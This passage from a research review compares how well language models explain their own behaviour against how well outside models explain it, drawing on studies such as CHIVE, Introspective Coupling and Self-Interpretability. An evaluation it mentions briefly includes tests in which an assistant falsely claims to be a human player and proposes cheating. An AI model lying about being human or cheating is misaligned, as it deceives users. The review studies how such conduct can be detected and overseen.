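The two outside models' scores are suspiciously low. GLM-5.3, another large model from outside the Qwen family, averaged 0.828 on the same conversations with no training for the task. GLM-5.3 may be more capable than the other two, but they did far worse even after training on tens of thousands of examples about Qwen.

The lying test shows the problem most clearly. An assistant that claims to be a "flesh-and-blood player" in an online game is lying, and anyone who reads the conversation can see it. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995, while the trained outsiders scored 0.627 and 0.562, although they needed no access to Qwen's internals to do well. The explainer could also read the proposed action and the assistant's reasoning in the cheating test. These two tests account for about two-thirds of Inkling-Small's deficit and half of Nemotron's.

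The answer format may have caused some of the trouble. In one half of the test with bets, the combined probability Inkling-Small gave the permitted answers did not reach 95% on any item. The observer was briefly given extra training on 320 examples in a tagged format like that of the test answers, and it isn't clear whether the outsiders were too.

A cross-trained observer also did badly on a task much closer to its training, multiple-choice questions about replies Qwen had not yet written. The cross-trained observer got 43% right, compared with 48% for untrained GLM-5.3, 58% for untrained Qwen and 63% for the observer.

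The best evidence of how much training helped the outsiders would be their scores before it, but the study doesn't report them. It reports only three learning rates for each outsider, and the average scores at those rates differ by less than 0.02, so small adjustments within that range wouldn't have helped. A higher rate might have, since the highest one reported was a fifth of the rate that worked best when the researchers trained Qwen on general examples of honest replies.

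Weak training could therefore explain much of the gap, or even all of the gap to a well-trained outsider. The observer's average was 0.131 higher than that of untrained Qwen answering as the assistant. GLM-5.3 would need to gain only 0.079 from the same training to match the observer.

A real self-advantage may still exist on questions that the conversation doesn't settle. On 400 cases about the user's opinion, untrained Qwen scored 0.754 when asked directly, while the much larger GLM-5.3 scored 0.697. Training Qwen on the honesty examples, which weren't about its own behaviour, raised its average over all five tests to 0.864. Qwen may have done well because the target was also Qwen, or because Qwen is good at such questions. Swapping the models' roles could separate these explanations, but the study has only one target.

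### Explanations from untrained models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a smaller but more consistent advantage without any training. In one of its examples, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would decide about a similar patient, for instance one of a different age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

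$$\text{normalised simulatability gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, removes a third of the errors.

In the five families tested, a model's own explanations removed more of the predictor's errors than other models' explanations did, by between 1.7 percentage points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 (GPT-5). For Qwen 3, the figures were 34.2% and 31.2%. If the predictor started at 70% accuracy, that difference would mean about one more correct prediction in every hundred.

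Some of the advantage may come from written reasoning. Four of the families reason in text before they answer, and a model can draw on that text when it explains itself. Gemma 3 doesn't reason in text and still had an advantage, though the smallest.

This is also a weaker test of privileged access than a matched comparison. The outsider had not studied the target, so its explanation may reflect its own reasons for giving the same answer. For example, two models can both diagnose heart disease while giving different weight to age. An outsider that had seen a few thousand of the target's diagnoses might learn those weights and explain the target as well as the target explains itself.

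The result may not extend far beyond such decisions, which involve a short list of facts and two possible answers. The CHIVE researchers gave five predictors Qwen3-8B's explanations of its own odd behaviour. The explanations didn't help before the model was trained. After training, they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific and confident but often wrong.

### What the outsider can read

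The sharpest disagreement is between the hint experiment and CHIVE, since both tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both directions. The choice of models therefore can't be the reason. The observer's test on users' opinions, in which the assistant judged who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, asks a similar question and makes a useful third case:

| | Li and colleagues, hints | *Would this change your answer?* | *Introspective Oversight*, users' opinions |
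|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Remove a hint | Almost anything | Remove the user's opinion |
| Explainer sees the target's reply | No | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the target's reply | One letter | Up to 500 tokens | Yes or no |
| Explainer trained to give | A verdict and the new answer | Yes or no | Answers in sentences |
| Self-advantage | Yes | None found | Yes, over weak outsiders |

In the comparison with hints, neither explainer saw the answer, but a copy of Qwen could simulate it, while Llama had to guess. In CHIVE, both explainers saw the reply and the rate of the behaviour, so the other model was given some of the information that only the self-explainer might otherwise have had.

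There is some evidence that the text of a CHIVE conversation contains most of the information these explainers could use. Claude Opus 4.8 had no training on either target, yet the trained models at best matched its performance. The researchers also gave Opus three tools that put a target's activations into words, but these did not improve its AUROC on Gemma 3 27B, which was 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. For one tool, they looked at 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, and the tool's descriptions explicitly indicated this for only three.

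The activations may still contain more information that the tools failed to extract. The observer's lead on users' opinions also counts against the explanation that the visible reply erased the self-advantage, since every model could read the reply there, but that lead was over outsiders that were probably badly trained. Removing the target's reply from the CHIVE prompts would test this explanation directly. If it is right, the self-explainer should then move ahead.

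### Replies that are too long to simulate

To simulate how it would answer without a hint, a model only has to ignore one line of the prompt it is reading, and the answer is a single letter. Simulation is much harder in CHIVE, where the explainer reads a description of the edit instead of the edited prompt. Before writing "yes" or "no", it would have to imagine the new prompt, work out a reply of up to 500 tokens, and estimate how often a certain behaviour would appear across many such replies.

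Binder and colleagues had found that models can't predict properties of their long replies, such as the main character of a story. If the self-advantage comes mainly from self-simulation, it should therefore disappear in CHIVE, as it did, and survive in the observer's test on opinions, where the assistant's verdict is one word. This explanation fits the "Are you sure?" test less clearly, because a model would probably have to simulate a first answer, the user's doubt and a second answer. That is harder than producing one letter but much easier than simulating 500 tokens.

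This explanation fits the results best, but it is untested. To test it, researchers could show both explainers the full edited prompt and separately analyse behaviours that appear in the first word or two of a reply. If it is right, the self-advantage should be largest for those behaviours.

### A yes or no, or the exact answer

It may be easier for another model to predict whether an answer will change than to predict the new answer. This could explain only part of why some comparisons find no self-advantage, because Qwen's 16.5-point lead on hints was on the part of the reply about whether the answer changed. But Llama's lead was clearer on the answer itself, so the kind of question seems to matter.

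What an explainer has to output may also affect what it learns in training. The hint explainers had to name the new answer as well as say whether it changed. To get the new answer right, a copy of the target has to find a way to produce its own answer, which also lets it judge whether the answer changed. A CHIVE explainer learns from 23,944 yes-or-no labels, one per example. It can lower its loss by learning which kinds of edit usually matter, and another model can learn that equally well.

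The observer fits this pattern, since it trained on about 3.5 million tokens of answers written in sentences and then showed its lead on questions with a few fixed answers. The idea is still a conjecture, but training the hint explainers on the verdict alone would be an easy way to test it. If Qwen's 16.5-point lead shrank, part of the difference would come from what the explainers learned to write.

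### Which cases the labels leave in

The CHIVE researchers wanted test cases with a clear cause, so they removed edits that changed several things at once and edits whose effect didn't recur when another agent repeated them. They also removed behaviours with only a vague explanation, which took out between a third and two-thirds of the claims. In their example of an unstable behaviour, a trivial rewording changes the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna.

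Keeping only cases whose causes can be put into words makes sense for a test of explanations, but it may remove the cases in which being the same model helps most. Binder and colleagues found a large self-advantage on arbitrary choices, such as which country a model would add to a list. Nobody can reason out why a model makes such a choice, but a copy of that model might make the same one. In the remaining cases, a capable outsider can often guess the cause, such as misleading names in a piece of code.

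Filtering out vague claims may have hidden a self-advantage. On the vague claims, Qwen3-8B trained on its own behaviour had an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.822 for Opus 4.8. On the claims that remained after filtering, the two were level. But Opus had not been trained on Qwen's behaviour, so training alone may explain the gap on the vague claims. Running the cross-trained Llama on the unfiltered claims would show whether it does, and would require no new training.

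Shared behaviour could also hide an advantage. If misleading names affect Llama as much as they affect Qwen, Llama can correctly predict Qwen's behaviour by simulating itself. *Masked by Consensus* found an advantage for the target's own activations only on questions where the models differed. The CHIVE researchers released investigations of both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so others could look for edits that affect only one model and score those separately.

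### Training and the breadth of the task

CHIVE offers two guesses about why its result differs from the one on hints. One is that self-advantages are fragile. Llama's failure to lead in the earlier version of the hint experiment supports this.

They also guess that a broad task needs more data before a self-advantage can appear. This could explain the CHIVE result, but not why Llama had no advantage in predicting its own response to pressure, which is a narrow task. Training both explainers on several times as many claims would test the guess.

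Fine-tuning might also have changed the self-explainer so much that it no longer resembled the target. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen with a penalty for changing its ordinary replies. Those replies stayed almost the same, but the explainer's predictions didn't improve. This kind of change therefore probably doesn't explain the null result, although the researchers didn't repeat the comparison with Llama under the penalty.

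The researchers asked the CHIVE-trained Qwen3-8B whether removing a hint or a user's opinion would change its answer. Based on the error rates they report, it was right in about 87% of cases with opinions and 65% of cases with hints on exam questions, compared with about 78% and 83% for Opus 4.8. They didn't give the cross-trained Llama this test, but doing so could separate the effect of the training's breadth from that of the test's breadth. If Llama fell behind Qwen after matching it on the broad claims, the kind of edit would matter more than the training. If Llama kept up, the cause would more likely be how the two studies trained their explainers or what information the explainers received.

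## Do a model's explanations follow it when its behaviour changes?

In several experiments, a model's explanations follow its changed behaviour, and sometimes they fit its current behaviour better than the behaviour described in the training labels. These experiments test self-access differently from a matched comparison, where the labels and the test questions concern the same behaviour. Suppose the labels record that Qwen switches from B to C when a hint is removed, but training then changes Qwen so that it answers B either way. A model that had memorised the labels would still report a switch to C. If Qwen reports that its answer stays B, it must have drawn on something other than the labels.

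That source need not be introspection. The training that changes a model's behaviour may separately change what the model says about itself, and another model might also be able to follow the change.

### Retraining GPT-4o on another model's answers

Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict its own answers and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. None of these examples asked for a prediction. The training also changed GPT-4o's answers to other kinds of prompt. In their example, its continuation of "France, Japan, Portugal" changes from Somalia to China, so the correct prediction of the continuation's second letter changes from "o" to "h".

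On prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. At least 43% matched neither. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. Models lost the ability to predict their new behaviour when the researchers used more than 1,000 of Claude's answers.

The new behaviour might have been easier to predict, for instance if GPT-4o now repeated the same few answers. So the researchers resampled the prompts to make always guessing the most common answer score the same before and after the change. GPT-4o still predicted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

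Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts. That is plausible, but they didn't train one to check, so the 13.7-point gap doesn't show that a model has an advantage in explaining itself.

### Labels that go out of date during training

Explanation training can change a model's behaviour, so Li and colleagues kept the original model as the target of the explanations. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked in *Introspective Coupling* whether the trained copy explains the original model or itself better.

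They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of the original Qwen's behaviour while holding its ordinary answers close to the original's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

In the first term, $q$ is a question about how the answer would change without some part of the prompt, and $e$ is the correct explanation for the original model. In the second, $x$ is an ordinary prompt, and $p_0$ and $p$ are the answer probabilities of the original model and the model in training. The KL divergence is zero when these probabilities match and grows as they differ more. If the original model gives A 80% and B 20%, and the trained model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.19. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the divergence, and the main experiments used 1.

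The second term reduced the change in behaviour but didn't prevent it. The researchers could therefore score each explanation twice, against the original's behaviour and against the trained model's own. They did this for three tasks:

| Task | What the researchers remove | Possible answers | Disagreements resolved in favour of current behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with a hint | The hint | Four options | 79% |
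| Personal disputes from Reddit | An instruction placed before the story | The writer is or isn't in the wrong | 82% |
| Requests that the model may refuse | A description of the user's role, such as sex-education teacher | Refuse or comply | 63% |

The last column covers only cases where the correct explanations for the original and trained models differ. Across all the exam questions, the trained Qwen correctly explained its own behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. The researchers call this tendency of explanations to follow a model's current behaviour "introspective coupling". They also found it on the exam questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two other sizes of Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

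The refusal result is the weakest, which may be partly due to how the researchers measured behaviour. They sampled a free-form reply and had another model judge whether it was a refusal. Some apparent changes may therefore be random differences between samples, which no explainer could predict.

Without the second term, the result reversed, and the trained model explained the original better than it explained itself. Its behaviour had also moved much further from the original's. During training on exam questions, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original's in only about 54% of cases, compared with about 86% when the term was included.

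Self-simulation would explain both results. While Qwen's behaviour stays close to the labels, it can get most of them right by working out how it would answer without the hint. Once Qwen has learned this method, it will also use it on questions where its answer has changed. If its behaviour moves too far from the labels, its own answer becomes a poor guide to them, and training rewards learning them some other way.

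### How wrong can the labels be?

Guo and colleagues tested how closely the labels had to match Qwen's behaviour. At every training step, they generated correct explanations of Qwen's current behaviour as labels, then replaced a chosen share with random wrong ones. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, Qwen explained itself better than it explained the original model. At 60% or below, its accuracy on both collapsed. Throughout, Qwen's answers matched the original model's only about half the time, so it seems to matter more that Qwen's behaviour matches the labels than that it matches the original model's behaviour.

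The lead is less surprising in this test, since most of the labels described Qwen's current behaviour. In a harder test, the researchers gradually replaced Qwen's labels with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while still keeping Qwen's answers close to the original Qwen's. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of examples. Even when every label came from Llama, the trained Qwen's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's or the original Qwen's. But their accuracy for its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%, so Llama's labels were a usable but inferior substitute.

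One reason cross-trained explainers fall behind may be that training a model on another model's behaviour can partly teach it to report its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After GPT-4o was trained on Llama's answers, its predictions still matched its own answers more often than Llama's.

The Llama result also shows that 70% agreement isn't always necessary, since 53% was enough. One difference is that the experiment with random errors used five times the usual learning rate. At the usual rate, wrong labels did too little damage for the researchers to find a threshold.

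Other results complicate the account further. Raising the learning rate moved Qwen's behaviour further from the original's, which should have weakened the effect, but its lead in explaining itself grew. Explanations of both models became less accurate, with accuracy falling faster for the original. With LoRA, the lead was absent up to rank 80 and appeared only at rank 96, although the lower-rank versions' behaviour had also changed. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that label agreement can't be the only factor.

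### Do answers and explanations use the same activations?

If a model works out its explanation by simulating its answer, changing the activations behind the answer should also change the explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this by activation patching. They chose pairs of exam questions with the same hint, such that removing it changed Qwen's answer to one question but not to the other. They then copied activations from one question into the other, one layer and token at a time, and measured

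$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}},$$

where $\ell$ is a logit, the raw score that a model gives to an output before turning scores into probabilities. Here the source is the question that supplied the activation, and the target is the question that received it. If the logit is 6 for the source, 2 for the target and 3 after the patch, the effect is 0.25.

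The researchers measured each patch's effect once when Qwen answered the question and once when it explained the hint's influence. Across layers and tokens, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 for the model whose explanations followed its behaviour, 0.53 for the model trained without the term that kept its behaviour from changing, and 0.20 for the original Qwen. In the first model, a patch that changed the answer therefore usually changed the explanation too, but this was less consistent in the other two.

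Some correlation is expected because both tasks require the model to read the same question, but the lower figures for the other two models suggest that this doesn't fully explain the result. A more serious limitation is that the 0.89 concerns the answer *with* the hint, while the explanation also has to name the answer *without* it. When the researchers repeated the test with the hintless answer, they found a positive correlation for patches in one direction and none in the other, and they couldn't explain the asymmetry. This version tests self-simulation more directly but gives it only partial support, and the results were noisier because the two prompts didn't share the patched tokens.

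### Questions about things that don't exist

Guo and colleagues invented exam questions about nonsense to give Qwen behaviour it couldn't have had before. One asks which "microphase label" the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", with options such as Rulven-di and Tilmare-zi. They trained Qwen to answer a set of these while also training it to explain the effect of hints, but only on real exam questions.

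Qwen then explained with 90.5% accuracy how hints affected its answers to the nonsense questions. It scored 79.8% on nonsense questions for which it had seen neither answers nor explanations. A second Qwen, which had the same explanation training but wasn't trained on nonsense questions, predicted the first model's behaviour no better than chance.

On the new questions, Qwen almost always followed the hint, so predicting whether its answer would change partly meant knowing whether the hint matched the option it would have chosen on its own. But Qwen also had to name that option. Its choices without the hint were spread almost evenly over the four options and had no basis in fact, so general knowledge or a habit of naming one letter would not have been enough to predict them.

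More ordinary training gave similar results. The researchers mixed in real chatbot conversations, unusually warm replies, web text or blunt refusals, all without explanations. In all four cases, Qwen's explanations fitted its changed behaviour better than they fitted the original model's behaviour. They also fitted the changed behaviour better than explanations from a Qwen without the extra training. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related approach, in which researchers train one adapter across many fine-tuned versions of a model and then use it to make a new version describe how it has changed.

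### Can a model report preferences that it was given?

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which GPT-4o learned the random preferences of 100 imaginary people. It asks about the decision process and not just its outcome. Each person chose between things of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth, and each option had five attributes. The researchers drew a weight $w_i$ from −100 to 100 for each attribute and scored an option as

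$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the attribute's value on a common scale. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, Macbeth would favour small condos with high ceilings. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini learned from 50 choices per person.

The researchers estimated the weights that each model had actually learned from its choices on new options. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They then trained it on correct reports for half of the people and tested it on the other half. The correlations between reported and actual weights were:

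| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model guessing the learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model, also trained on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untaught preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untaught preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The separate conversations kept the models from inferring the weights from their own choices. The last two rows cover 100 new people whose preferences the researchers never taught the models. Training on reports helped there too. But those preferences are probably closer to common sense, and the researchers did not have an outside model guess them.

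The main objection is that the choices may have taught the models a fact about Macbeth, which they later recalled without examining how they decide. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. More generally, Morris and Plunkett (2025) explain in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that fine-tuning may change a model's decisions and its reports by separate routes. The reports would then be accurate without depending on the process they describe. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) has a simple possible example. After being fine-tuned to begin its replies with randomly assigned words, Qwen3-8B could name those words when asked, perhaps because it had linked each prompt to its word.

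In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the separate routes in Qwen3-32B. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices, so learning to make the choices was not enough to produce accurate reports. By step 3,000, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on reports.

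The researchers next trained small LoRA additions on top of these two versions, each for one new person, and kept 32 pairs in which both members chose well but only one reported accurately. For each addition, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the model that already put things into words to use it. Consistent with this, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reported more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

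They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, then tested the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover a given share of the full effect. This is evidence against entirely separate routes, at least on average. But the two groups overlapped, and some accurate reporters had low similarity, so a particular accurate report could still come from a separate route.

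*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the objection that a model may retrieve a stored fact about itself instead of monitoring a decision. This could be true even if choosing and reporting use some of the same parts of the model. For example, Qwen could store "Macbeth likes high ceilings" once and use it both to choose and to report. The report would then depend on something that drives the choice, but Qwen would not have observed itself choosing.

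### Could an outsider follow the change?

Another model could probably report the random weights too. If researchers trained Llama on the same 5,000 choices, it might learn to choose and report as GPT-4o did. Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes anything that can be inferred from a model's training data. The weights can be inferred from the choices, so GPT-4o's reports of them would not count.

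To check whether the changed behaviour had just become easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on correct explanations of the changed Qwen, while keeping its answers close to the changed Qwen's. The copy explained the changed Qwen correctly 78.5% of the time. The changed Qwen explained itself correctly about 88% of the time, even though it had been trained on explanations of the original. The copy also explained itself better than it explained the changed Qwen.

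This is close to a matched comparison, and it favours the self-explainer by about 9.5 points. Both models started as the same Qwen, so shared architecture, tokenizer and original training text can't explain the lead. On features, however, the closely related Llama-3-8B did as well as the target. The difference makes sense if explaining behaviour involves simulating it. Two related models can interpret the same vector equally well, but where their answers differ, each will simulate its own answer. Many of the changed answers may also have been nearly tied with an alternative, so that a small change in weights could change them, and labels for other questions would be little help in predicting those.

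The fresh copy was the only outsider tested, though, and a more capable model might have done better. The nonsense questions would be a good way to test one. An outsider trained on the same nonsense answers could learn them as Qwen did, but it would presumably make its own arbitrary choices on new nonsense questions. The 79.8% should therefore be hard for it to match, even if it had also trained on Qwen's explanations.

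Binder and colleagues' experiment needs a similar addition. They had already trained a Llama model to predict GPT-4o's behaviour. They could fine-tune that model on the same 1,000 answers from Claude, then ask it to predict the changed GPT-4o. Both models would have moved towards Claude, so Llama might predict part of the change without any access to GPT-4o. Only the part Llama failed to predict would count towards a self-advantage.
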